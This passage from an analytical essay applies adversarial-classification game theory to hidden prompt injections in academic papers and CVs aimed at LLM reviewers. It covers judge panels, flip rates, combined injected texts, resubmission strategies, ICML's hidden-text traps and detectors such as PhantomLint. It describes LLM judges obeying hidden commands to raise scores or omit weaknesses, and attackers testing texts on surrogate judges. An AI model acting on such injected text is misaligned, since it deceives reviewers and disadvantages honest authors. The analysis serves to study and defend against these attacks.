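where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have been expected to agree on a wrong answer less than once. With that correlation, even an endless supply of similar judges would be worth no more than 2.6 votes.

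Other panels gave similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt are equivalent to about 2.6. It reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a new family therefore helps more than adding a new prompt, but neither helps nearly as much as adding an independent judge.

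These studies measured ordinary mistakes, and hidden text may produce a different pattern. Two models can make similar mistakes about clean papers and still react very differently to an injected command, as DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5 do. A majority vote depends on how many members the particular text can flip. In a hypothetical panel of three, a text flips two judges 90% of the time each and the third 5% of the time. If they err independently, the majority flips 82% of the time, compared with 62% for one judge picked at random. If the text instead flips one judge 90% of the time and the other two 5% of the time each, the majority flips 9% of the time, compared with 33% for a judge picked at random.

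Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, directly tested panels under attack. Committees of seven varied models reduced the attack success rate to between 10% and 19%, compared with 32% to 67% for other single defences. The models are old, and the paper lists only five judges, so it is unclear which models made up a committee of seven. The result still fits the arithmetic if most members resisted each attack.

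### Added text that lowers the score

The premise of a fixed rule also requires each change to move the text a definite amount closer to a flipped verdict. The 2004 method for finding the minimum-cost disguise depends on this because it adds up the separate effects of the words. With LLM judges, some changes that look helpful to the attacker make a flip less likely.

Sahoo and colleagues tested hidden text claiming that other people had endorsed the paper. One such claim lowered Falcon 3's average total score by 4.07 points out of 35, and another lowered Gemma 3's by 3.95. A claim of general approval lowered GPT-5's by 0.96. A drop of less than a point could be ordinary variation, but a four-point drop is large for an average over 200 documents. The direction of the effect was also hard to predict. On Gemma 3, a claim of expert endorsement lowered the acceptance rate by about 9 percentage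 points, while a claim of non-expert endorsement raised it by about 14.

The effect of combining texts can be just as unpredictable. Zhou and colleagues tested a blunt command and a recommendation to accept, separately and together. If the effects were additive, the combined text would raise the rating by the sum of the two separate changes.

| Judge | Command alone | Recommendation alone | Sum | Combined text |
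|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | +0.66 | +0.92 | +1.58 | +2.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.11 | +0.04 | −0.07 | +1.91 |
| GPT-5 | +0.05 | +0.82 | +0.87 | +0.20 |

On Gemini, two texts that had no effect separately added almost two points when combined. On GPT-5, as described earlier, the command removed most of the recommendation's benefit.

The comparison is imperfect because the combined text also included a request not to mention the paper's weaknesses. That request can explain most of the surplus on DeepSeek. In a separate test on 50 papers, a command with this request raised DeepSeek's rating by 1.65, and adding the 0.92 for the recommendation gives 2.57, close to the observed 2.80. The request can't easily explain the GPT-5 result, where a longer text with an additional favourable request did worse than the recommendation alone.

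Because of such effects, an attacker can't rely on ranking texts and adding the best ones until the gap closes. The 15 texts in Sahoo and colleagues' study can be combined in 32,767 ways, and the results for each text alone are little help in finding the best combination. Lowd and Meek's guarantee of a disguise at most twice as large as necessary also fails, because its proof adds up the effects of the changes. Even if extra words add nothing to the cost of evasion, an author therefore still has a reason to leave some out. The theory is still right that allowing a new kind of change can't raise the minimum cost of evasion.

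### Randomness as a defence

Defenders can also add randomness on purpose. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, studied a defender who picks one of two classifiers at random for each input. Let *p* be the probability of using the first, and Δ the share of inputs on which the two disagree. In a targeted attack, the attacker prepares an input that is certain to fool one of the classifiers, and it fools the other with probability 1 − Δ. The attacker's chances are then:

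- 1 − Δ + *p*Δ for an attack on the first classifier
- 1 − *p*Δ for an attack on the second

The attacker chooses the option more likely to succeed, so the defender does best by making both equally likely to succeed, which happens at *p* = 1/2. The attack then succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, however accurate the two classifiers are.

Randomising between classifiers works well only if they often disagree, and two accurate classifiers can't disagree often. If each makes mistakes on 5% of inputs, they disagree on at most 10%, and the attack still succeeds at least 95% of the time. If the attacker finds an input that fools both, randomising gives no protection. Against indiscriminate attacks, which aren't tailored to a particular input, Vorobeychik and Li find that the defender should usually use only the more accurate classifier.

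For LLM judges, Δ is probably the wrong measure, because two models can agree on clean papers and still react differently to hidden text. In an invented example that uses flip rates instead, text A flips judge 1 90% of the time and judge 2 5% of the time, while text B flips them 40% and 50% of the time. If a conference always uses judge 2, the attacker can choose text B and flip 50% of verdicts. If it uses judge 1 for 47% of papers and judge 2 for the rest, both texts flip about 45%, so the attacker can't do better by switching. Adding the more vulnerable judge therefore lowers the flip rate by about five percentage points, a small gain for having to run two systems.

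Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, looked for a Nash equilibrium, which Dalvi and colleagues had left aside. They conclude that the defender generally has to randomise. If the threshold is fixed, the attacker stays just below it, and if the attacker always does the same thing, the defender moves the threshold to catch it. Both players therefore use mixed strategies, choosing at random with specific probabilities.

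In the model, an attack *v* brings a reward *R*(*v*), and detection reduces the attacker's payoff by *c*. If π(*v*) is the chance of detection, the attacker's average payoff is *R*(*v*) − *c*π(*v*). All the attacks used in equilibrium must have the same average payoff, or the attacker would drop the worse ones. An attack with a reward of 5 must therefore face a higher chance of detection than one with a reward of 2. If *c* is 10, the difference is 30 percentage points. The defender can produce this difference by drawing the threshold at random from a suitable range.

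The model assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught, as a publisher of fake news keeps the advertising money. Dritsoula and colleagues say that it doesn't fit spam filtering, because a blocked message earns nothing. It doesn't fit a paper rejected for hidden text either. The lesson for LLM judges is that protective randomness has to be chosen with the attacker's rewards in mind. Sampling noise isn't chosen that way, and it also changes the verdicts on honest papers.

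### Attackers who can try again

Later work partly answers Lowd and Meek's question about noisy classifiers. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), random answers misled an attacker who took each one at face value. An attacker who repeated each query and discarded those with inconsistent answers did 16.7% better. Noise therefore increases the number of queries needed for learning without preventing it. If a binary search needs six correct answers in a row and each has a 13.6% chance of being wrong, all six are right only 42% of the time. Taking the majority of 11 independent answers at each step raises this to about 99%, but requires 66 queries instead of 6. The actual number would be higher, because answers are noisiest near the threshold, where the search makes most of its queries.

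The attacker can also look for an input that works despite the noise. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an input that fools a classifier under a moderate number of random choices will often fool it under new ones. An author could test a hidden text ten times on a surrogate judge and keep it only if it nearly always works. With GPT-5, ten reviews would cost about 45 cents.

Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, reports that adding randomness during both training and use made a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, more robust on spam and intrusion data. But Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, found that most of the protection in three randomised image classifiers came from parts of the design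 other than randomness. One defence, which takes a vote over several noisy copies of an image, worked about as well with noise that was the same every time, provided it used five or more copies. Another kept 67% accuracy under attack with fixed noise and 88% with random noise, but alternating between three fixed patterns was enough to make up the difference.

Lucas and colleagues also show that randomness is a weakness if the attacker can resubmit. A classifier that catches an attack with probability *p* catches it *N* times in a row with probability *p*ᴺ, while a deterministic one gives the same answer every time. Authors can likewise send a rejected paper to another journal. If hidden text has an independent 30% chance of flipping the verdict at each of four journals, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If all four used the same deterministic judge, text that failed at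 the first would fail at the rest. Each submission also adds to the risk of discovery, which limits how many times an author can try.

The benchmark of Li and colleagues suggests that whether knowledge of a judge stays useful after the judge is updated depends on what the company changed. Such knowledge stayed useful for a year with Gemini but became nearly useless with OpenAI's models.

### Which departures matter most

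Sampling noise matters little when a text flips a judge's verdict nearly always or nearly never. At intermediate success rates, it helps authors who can resubmit and hurts those who have only one chance and need a reliable result. Model updates and judge instructions that the author doesn't know tend to favour the defender, because they make advance testing less reliable and the author can't correct the text after submitting it. This advantage is uncertain, since an update can also make a judge more lenient or more likely to follow hidden instructions.

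A human who can overrule the judge probably changes the outcome most. Sahoo and colleagues assume a reviewer who never checks, and call this the worst case. As an invented example, suppose hidden text makes an LLM judge accept both a borderline paper and a hopeless one 80% of the time. If a person who reads both papers overrules 10% of the acceptances for the borderline one and 90% for the hopeless one, the final flip rates are 72% and 8%. How far a paper falls short of acceptance could therefore affect the final decision even if it doesn't affect the LLM judge's verdict.

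## Whether the defender can know the attacker

The fourth premise of the 2004 model is that the defender, Classifier, knows the attacker's costs, gain and strategy. Classifier can therefore work out the best disguise for any spam message, just as the spammer can. When a harmless-looking message arrives, Classifier works backwards to find the spam messages that a rational spammer would have turned into exactly this one.

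### The adversary-aware filter

An ordinary naive Bayes filter compares how often spammers and innocent senders would produce the message *x*′. Dalvi and colleagues point out that an attack changes only one quantity in this comparison, the probability of seeing *x*′ given that it is spam. Innocent senders alter nothing, so their side stays the same. The new probability is a sum over every original message *x* that the spammer might have started with:

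*P*ᴬ(*x*′ | spam) = Σₓ *P*(*x* | spam) · *P*ᴬ(*x*′ | *x*, spam)

The last factor is the chance that the spammer turns *x* into *x*′. A rational spammer with known costs always makes the same choice, so this factor is either 1 or 0. The sum therefore has two parts:

*P*ᴬ(*x*′ | spam) = [sum of *P*(*x* | spam) over the other messages whose best disguise is *x*′] + *I*(*x*′) · *P*(*x*′ | spam)

*I*(*x*′) is 1 if a spammer who started with *x*′ would send it unchanged, and 0 if not.

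In an invented example, *x*′ turns up 4 times per million messages as spam and once as innocent mail before any attack. The filter in the main experiment blocks a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as innocent, so *x*′ passes. Now suppose two other spam messages, which turn up 30 and 20 times per million, each lack one harmless word found in *x*′, and adding that word is the lowest-cost disguise for each. The spam total becomes 4 + 30 + 20 = 54, and Classifier blocks *x*′. The total can rise this much because a good padding word is rare in spam, so the versions without it are much more common.

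The same reasoning protects some honest senders whose messages look like spam. A spammer would have disguised such a message, so its arrival without a disguise is evidence that no spammer sent it.

Checking every possible original would take too long, but a rational spammer makes no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one change must get the message blocked again. This rules out most candidates. In the experiments, Dalvi and colleagues got good predictions by summing over only the originals that differed from *x*′ by a single change.

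The table shows how many of the 481 Ling-Spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for blocking an innocent email was 10.

| Attack | Ordinary filter, no attack | Ordinary filter, attacked | Adversary-aware filter, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added words, 1 per word | 94 | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, 0.1 per character | 94 | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms, 1 per replacement | 94 | 408 | 164 |

Knowing the attacker let the defender undo nearly all the damage from added words and 244 of the 314 extra misses (78%) caused by synonyms. The number of innocent emails blocked fell from 2 to 0 with added words and from 2 to 1 with synonyms.

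### What the filter has to assume

These results depend on the strong assumptions that both players know all the costs and gains and that nobody has tampered with the training mail. They also assume that the spammer always finds the best attack on the ordinary filter, without suspecting that Classifier has replaced it. Dalvi and colleagues programmed both players, so the simulated spammer matched Classifier's assumptions exactly, which makes 93 missed messages a best case.

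The defence depends heavily on the assumption that the attacker plays optimally. Suppose a spammer adds so many extra words that removing any one of them would still not get the message blocked. Classifier then finds no spam message for which this is the optimal disguise, so it falls back on the ordinary probabilities and lets the message through. Authors who hide text seem to overshoot in the same way, since some ready-made texts push ratings far above any plausible threshold.

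The derivation also requires every change to cost something, so it can't say which of many free hidden texts a rational author would pick.

With hidden text, however, the defender has an advantage that a spam filter lacks. Padding words in an email look like any other words, so Classifier has to infer the original message from the spammer's costs. An operator who compares a paper's page with its text layer can read the original on the page, without knowing anything about the author. This comparison doesn't help with a rewritten abstract, because the operator would have to know what the author would otherwise have written, which is the problem the 2004 method tries to solve.

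### A distribution over attackers

*Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's costs and aims. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender instead describes those costs and aims with probability distributions.

1. Train an ordinary filter on mail that nobody has tampered with.
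2. When a message *x*′ arrives, list the messages that an attacker could have turned into it.
3. For each of these, draw 1,000 imaginary attackers at random, with different gains, costs, appetites for risk and beliefs about the filter. Work out the best attack for each one.
4. Take the share of imaginary attackers who would produce *x*′ as the chance that the real one did.
5. Multiply each original's probability by this share, add up the results, and compare the total with the probability that the message is innocent.

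The 2004 filter is the special case in which every share is 0 or 1. In the invented example, suppose 70% of the imaginary attackers would disguise the first spam message as *x*′ and 40% would disguise the second. The spam total is then 4 + 21 + 8 = 33, and Classifier still blocks *x*′. If only 2% would disguise each message this way, the total is 5 and *x*′ passes.

The attacker's beliefs about the filter are the hardest part to model because they depend on what the attacker thinks the defender believes about the attacker, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping at the level where the defender has no more information.

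They tested the method on three collections of email, with a spammer who could add at most two words. To save time, this version sampled half of the possible originals.

| Collection | Spam missed, ordinary filter (%) | Spam missed, risk analysis (%) | Accuracy, ordinary filter (%) | Accuracy, risk analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Spambase | 60.1 | 18.7 | 72.4 | 90.4 |
| Enron-Spam | 100 | 30.5 | 53.4 | 82.4 |
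| Ling-Spam | 100 | 5.7 | 80.0 | 95.8 |

In a separate test with one added word, the attacker's beliefs could differ from the ones the defender expected. When the difference was small, a filter that assumed full knowledge did about as well as risk analysis. When it was large, risk analysis was more accurate, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. But using wider distributions to allow for more uncertainty made risk analysis less accurate when the attacker behaved as expected.

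A defender against hidden text would need data on who inserts it and what they write. The best data so far come from hiring. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%. In more than 90% of the flagged CVs, the hidden text was material such as lists of skills or descriptions of experience, presumably meant to match keywords in the job advert, and contained no instruction. None of the flagged CVs contained the near-nonsense strings that an optimising program produces.

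A defender who modelled applicants on the academic literature, which mostly studies commands, would therefore expect the wrong attack. The distribution also changes over time. In the data set that goes back furthest, the share of flagged CVs was 0.6% to 0.8% until 2023, about 1.2% in 2024 and 0.67% in the second half of 2025.

### Authors with sound papers

Both methods still assume that innocent senders don't alter their messages. Naveiro and colleagues note that one could drop this assumption too, by summing over the possible original messages for innocent senders in the same way. The defender would then need a second distribution, for how innocent senders behave.

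When the theory is applied to peer review, the malicious input is a paper that deserves rejection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 papers in 100 are weak and 40 are sound. If 5% of the weak papers and none of the sound ones contain hidden text, any paper with hidden text is weak. If 2% of the sound papers also contain it, we'd expect 3 weak papers and 0.8 sound ones with hidden text, so a paper with hidden text has a 79% chance of being weak. If the rate is 5% in both groups, the chance is 60%, the same as for a paper picked at random.

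Authors who believe in their papers do have a motive to hide text. One who spoke to the Blog of the APA had earlier had a paper rejected after what looked like an AI-written review, although the other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance. The reviewer didn't answer follow-up questions, and the editors didn't assign a replacement. Keuper calls such hidden text a form of "revenge" for suspected AI reviews. TechSpot's *Researchers are hiding prompts in academic papers to manipulate AI peer review* traces one early suggestion to Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, who proposed on social media that authors use hidden prompts to protect themselves against harsh LLM reviews.

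The author interviewed by the Blog of the APA compared the hidden text to hot sauce in a packed lunch that a colleague keeps stealing, which harms only someone who breaks the rules. The comparison leaves out the author's own gain. A favourable review helps the paper against honest competitors, whereas hot sauce doesn't make the lunch better for its owner. The author said that in hindsight a neutral request would have been better, but added that a reviewer who noticed an obvious trap could avoid it. Lin suggests a less obvious trap, in which hidden text makes an LLM swap some letters for lookalikes from another alphabet that an editor can search for.

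Many authors who hide text may not have weighed costs and gains. Lin thinks their motives range from naive copying to calculated manipulation. If copying is common, a defender who collects the hidden texts in circulation may predict the next attack better than one who models the authors' costs.

A rival could also use hidden text to get someone else's paper rejected, and experiments with hidden instructions to reject a paper show that some judges would follow them. The rival would first need to be able to edit the file, which an outsider normally can't do. No known peer-review case fits this description. The Brazilian petition comes closest, since its hidden text was apparently meant to weaken the other side's reply.

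### Hidden text from the organisers

Conference organisers, who do have access to every file, have inserted hidden text on a large scale. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of ICML 2026 describe using hidden text to instruct AI reviewers to include two phrases, drawn at random for each submission from a dictionary of 170,000. The chance of drawing a particular pair was below one in ten billion, so an honest reviewer would hardly ever use both by accident.

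Agarwal and colleagues acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. They found 795 reviews that broke this agreement, about 1% of all reviews, from 506 people, and a human checked each one. Of these people, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own work considered, and ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They say the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, who paste in the PDF and copy out the answer, and that the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. This may help explain why they caught so few, when 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM.

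Every submission that ICML sent out contained hidden text, so a reviewer who found some learned nothing about the authors. NeurIPS 2026 used a similar method, and Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, told The Transmitter that he initially rejected a paper because he mistakenly thought its authors had inserted the text. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about it online. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same text in all four papers she reviewed, and in the conference's copy of her own. The organisers told reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers, but reviewers who marked a paper down without mentioning the text didn't get that instruction.

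Auer says that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. But Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of copied AI reviews.

In the 2004 game, only the person who benefits from a wrong verdict changes the input, so the game does not cover the organisers' text. Torrielli and colleagues instead model peer review as a contest among authors, reviewers and organisers with different incentives. The same hidden text can then be an author's attack or an organiser's test of the reviewer.

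### A game in which everyone responds

Strategic classification assumes that anyone facing a decision may adapt to it, including people who deserve a good result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) calls the two players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule. Contestant sees the rule and may then change an input *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), which both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant makes the change only if it turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants to classify people by their original inputs.

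Hardt and colleagues say that the 2004 game suits school admissions poorly, because both sides gain when a good college admits a good student. They call the game zero-sum, which isn't quite accurate, since its players have separate costs and gains, but its Adversary does gain only when Classifier makes a mistake.

The paper's example is a school that uses the number of books in a pupil's home to predict success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants pupils whose homes have more than 50 books, a place is worth 2 to each family, and each book costs 0.1. Families will buy up to 19 books to win a place, because 20 would cost as much as the place is worth. The school should therefore set the bar at 70. A family with 50 books won't buy the 20 it needs, while a family with 60 will buy ten. The school admits the pupils it wants, but some of their families have to buy books only to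 qualify.

Hardt and colleagues show that when costs in this model are linear, an optimal rule for Jury weights each feature in proportion to its cost, so a feature that anyone can change for free gets no weight. For hidden text, this means the judge should decide as if the text weren't there. The result holds whatever people's motives for inserting the text, including when their papers are sound.

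The model fits hidden text less well in other ways. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as behaviour that is neither dishonest nor against the rules. That describes a polished abstract better than a hidden command, which several conferences forbid. The model also assumes a public rule, which an LLM judge doesn't have. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines a Jury that keeps its rule secret, so Contestant responds to a guess. Jury then no longer knows how Contestant will behave, and can go wrong if it designs the rule as if the guess were correct. Even when the rule is public, the best one can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the Jury and Contestant game and describes finding its global optimum as computationally intractable.

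Strategic classification also leaves out competition between contestants. In the CV rankings of *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added text helped reliably when few candidates used it. If everyone used it equally well, the ranking would hardly change. But if a judge accepts papers that score above a fixed threshold, hidden text could get every paper accepted.

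Strategic classification is therefore the better model for rewritten abstracts, and its advice about free changes is useful for hidden text. The 2004 game better fits an author who knows a paper is bad and wants to deceive the judge.

### Removing the text and punishing the author

A conference that finds hidden text has to decide whether the judge should see it and whether to punish anyone. The motive for hiding the text matters only for the second decision.

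Some hidden text isn't meant to influence anyone. Zhang and colleagues ran two detectors on 62,029 CVs and checked samples by hand. One used formatting rules followed by an LLM check, and the other compared page images with the extracted text.

| Flagged by | CVs | Checked | Judged deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Formatting rules only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
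| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The false alarms from the formatting rules included decorative text and leftovers from file conversion. Those from the image comparison often involved plainly visible text. The clean sample of 100 unflagged CVs is reassuring but small. If 3% of all unflagged CVs contained hidden manipulation, a sample of that size would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

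Suppose that acting correctly on a deliberate insertion has a benefit of 1, punishing an innocent person has a harm of 20, and removing a harmless leftover has a harm of 0.05 (all invented values). Punishment is then justified only if the probability that the text is deliberate exceeds 20/21, or about 95%, while removal is justified above about 5%. A CV flagged by both detectors meets both thresholds, but one flagged by a single detector meets only the threshold for removal.

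Removing hidden text usually does little harm because the visible document stays the same. The main exception is a scanned document whose only machine-readable words are in an invisible layer. The operator shouldn't delete that layer without another way to read the page.

The case for punishing hidden text without asking about motives is that it rarely gets into a paper by accident, and that a request for praise benefits the author whatever the motive. For this reason, Lin classes hiding such text as a questionable research practice, a label that describes the conduct without assuming bad intent. A rule requiring proof of intent would also be hard to enforce, since anyone caught could claim to have been testing the reviewers.

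The conferences' rules on hidden text depend on the author's purpose. Under ICML's 2025 statement, quoted in Willison (2025), hidden text is misconduct if the author meant it to win a favourable review, but acceptable as a way to detect AI reviewers. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the policy for 2026, also defines prompt injection by the intention to manipulate LLMs. The wording of the hidden text is usually the best evidence of that intention, since asking for a harmless phrase in the review doesn't help the paper.

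The wording of hidden text doesn't show who inserted it. The author interviewed by the Blog of the APA added it without asking the co-authors, who had learned of it by the time the conference rejected the paper for misconduct. ICML's 2026 penalties can apply to co-authors who didn't know about the text, which gives co-authors a reason to check the file. A conference that adds its own hidden text should at least keep the originally uploaded file, or it may be unable to show whose text a reviewer found.

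## What happens when the defender responds

The adversary-aware filter of 2004 is designed to counter a single attack, and the analysis doesn't cover what the spammer does next. A real spammer would notice that fewer messages were getting through and try something else. Authors who hide text can do the same once conferences start scanning for it, so the cost of evasion depends on how both sides keep adapting.

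### A game that never settles

Dalvi and colleagues also simulated a longer contest on the Ling-Spam collection, in which the spammer could only add words. In each round, the spammer trained a simple naive Bayes model on the current filter's verdicts and computed the best attack on that model. The filter then adapted to the attack. The two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's average payoff kept alternating between two values.

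This happens because padding words wear out and then recover. A word helps the spammer if it is common in innocent mail and rare in spam. Once spammers add it to most of their messages, it is no longer rare in spam, and the next filter stops treating it as a sign of innocence. Spammers switch to other words, the old word becomes rare in spam again, and the filter after that trusts it once more. In an invented example, a word occurs in 10% of innocent mail throughout:

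| Round | Spam containing the word (%) | Log-odds the filter then learns | Spammer's next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −2.3 | Add the word |
| 2 | 80 | +2.1 | Leave it out |
| 3 | 1 | −2.3 | Add it again |

Spammers use other words in the rounds between. If those words are weaker, the filter does better in those rounds, which would explain the two alternating payoffs. The adapting filter still did better in every round than a plain naive Bayes filter, so adapting was worthwhile even though the contest had no end.

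The cycle depends on each new model being trained only on the latest round's mail, so that it forgets earlier rounds. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), Li and Vorobeychik keep the old training data, add the new attacks and retrain. They show that if this process converges, it minimises an upper bound on the filter's losses under attack.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out what a defender who never forgets can achieve. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, testing finds each unrepaired one with probability at least ε per round, and every repair works and lasts. The chance that any attack still works after *t* rounds is then at most

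*N*(1 − ε)ᵗ

If there are 1,000 possible attacks and the defender has a 5% chance of finding each one per round (invented values), the chance that any remain unfound after 200 rounds is at most 3.5%. But if new attacks keep becoming possible, the defender can eventually repair every particular attack and still be open to some attack at every moment. A defence that blocks hidden instructions one wording at a time is in this position, because there is no practical limit to the number of wordings.

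### When one side commits first

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues replace the endless rounds with a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. In their version the attacker leads, by choosing a way *T* of altering malicious inputs. The defender observes the altered inputs and picks the classification rule that makes its mistakes least costly. The attacker foresees this reply and chooses

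*T*ᵉ = the *T* that maximises *W*(*T*)

where *W*(*T*) is the attacker's profit from the inputs that still pass after the defender's best reply. At this point neither side gains by changing its move, so the game has an equilibrium.

One of their experiments uses a single warning sign, such as a blacklisted address, that is either present or absent. In an illustrative set of 100 messages, 80 are spam. The sign appears in 64 of the spam messages and 2 of the 20 innocent ones, and blocking an innocent message counts as three times as bad as missing a spam message.

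Suppose the spammer removes the sign from 38 of the 64. Now 54 spam messages and 18 innocent ones lack the sign. Blocking these would stop the 54 spam messages, but the harm to the 18 innocent ones would count as 3 × 18 = 54, so the filter would gain nothing. If the spammer removed one more sign, the filter would do better to block everything. The spammer therefore stops at 38, and the filter blocks only messages with the sign. In this equilibrium, 54 of the 80 spam messages get through.

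A more cautious filter does worse. If blocking an innocent message is six times as bad as missing a spam message, the spammer removes the sign from 52 messages, and catching the 12 that still have it no longer justifies blocking the 2 innocent messages that also have it. The equilibrium filter then lets all the mail through, even though the sign originally appeared in 80% of spam and only 10% of innocent mail.

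Penalties can change the outcome only if they are large enough. In another experiment, the feature was a number that averaged 1 for malicious inputs and 5 for innocent ones, and the attacker gained 1 when a malicious input passed unaltered. The attacker's gain fell close to zero once the penalty reached about 0.2 per unit of change. At that rate, moving a typical malicious input from 1 to 5 would incur a penalty of 0.8. Raising the penalty hardly changed what the attacker did below one threshold or above a second, higher one. With the present-or-absent sign, only a very heavy penalty discouraged the attacker.

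When the equilibrium is this poor for the defender, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues recommend changing the game, either by measuring something new or by making the attacker's changes harder. Their example is a lender that starts verifying whether applicants own their homes, so that a false claim is no longer easy to make. A conference that checks uploaded files for hidden text changes the game in the same way.

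The defender can also move first. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, it invests either in finding weaknesses before an attack or in repairing them faster afterwards. This order fits a conference that announces its checks and penalties before authors submit, whereas a company that retrains its model after seeing attacks moves second. In their experiments, faster repair could shorten a compromise without making it less likely. That would do little for a conference that never revisits its decisions, because the author needs only one successful review.

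### Comparing the page with the text

A defence can target the concealment itself, whatever the hidden instruction is. Murray's PhantomLint does this in two stages. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble instructions to an LLM, measuring how close they are in meaning to ten stock phrases. It then renders the smallest part of the page that should contain each suspicious passage, reads that image with OCR, and lists any words in the extracted text that are missing from the image. If the missing words overlap with the suspicious passage, it reports a hidden prompt.

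The comparison doesn't depend on how the author hid the text. Murray made 26 test documents covering nine hiding methods, and the tool found the prompt in every one. It also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents known to contain one, mostly CVs and preprints, and flagged none of six documents whose prompts were visible to readers.

To measure false alarms, Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025. It flagged three (0.092%), all by mistake. OCR had misread unusual letters in two and very small print in the third. Each paper took about 68 seconds on a laptop. At that speed, the 22,977 papers in the AAAI pilot would take one laptop about 18 days, or 20 laptops less than a day.

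The perfect detection rate probably overstates how well the tool works. The tool runs OCR only on passages that resemble its stock phrases, so it can miss hidden text that is worded differently. Murray also found many of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases much like the tool's stock phrases. The tool found no hidden prompts in the 3,257 papers, although the ICML organisers had reported some in accepted papers. The authors may have removed them before Murray downloaded the files, or the tool may have missed them.

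Running OCR on every passage would remove the dependence on wording, but it would take more computing time and cause more false alarms, such as those Zhang and colleagues found when they compared images with text in CVs.

### A benchmark with harmless twins

The CrackedPDFs benchmark of Thienpreecha and Subramanian tests detectors on a much larger and more controlled collection of 29,322 one-page PDFs, generated from 4,983 base documents. Of the PDFs, 9,774 contain injected text. The rest are clean originals or harmless variants matched to an injected file from the same base document.

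Because software generated every file, a detector could score well by recognising traces of the generating program, which would be useless on real papers. Thienpreecha and Subramanian therefore checked whether a detector could tell an injected file from its harmless twin. They also kept all versions of a base document together, so that no detector was trained on one version and tested on another.

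The test set had 2,919 files, 973 of them injected. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it found with the share of its alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| File structure and extracted text together (hybrid) | 0.960 |
| File structure only, XGBoost | 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| File structure only, logistic regression | 0.502 |
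| Extracted text only, PromptGuard | 0.390 |

PromptGuard, a classifier that Meta trained to recognise prompt injections, detected only 25.2% of the injected files. It received only the extracted text, which didn't show that anything had been hidden. Structure alone wasn't enough either, so the best detector still relied partly on the text's content. Another text-only model scored perfectly, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discount that result because the model relied on markers that their own program had put in the injected files.

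The hybrid detector missed 2 of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 others, or 4%. At a conference where 100 of 10,000 papers contained injected text, it would find nearly all of them but also flag about 400 others, so only one flagged paper in five would contain an attack. The false-alarm rate on real papers might be lower, since they don't include harmless twins made to resemble attacks. It might also be higher, since real papers are longer and more varied than the generated pages.

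In the main test, the detector ranked every injected file above its twin. Its results varied on kinds of attack it hadn't trained on. With acrostics, it ranked the injected file higher only 42.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian didn't test attackers who knew about the detector and tried to evade it.

### Giving the judge only page images

An operator can also avoid the problem without detecting anything, by giving the judge images of the pages. Zhou and colleagues place such systems outside the scope of their attack. In the 2004 model, page images make the cost of using white text infinite, whatever its wording.

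This defence blocks only text that doesn't appear in the picture. An author can still alter the figures, as *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* showed, or add small print that a hurried person would overlook. The conference also can't make reviewers use such a system. It can remove the text layer from the files before sending them out, but the pages are then hard to search and don't work with the screen readers that blind reviewers use.

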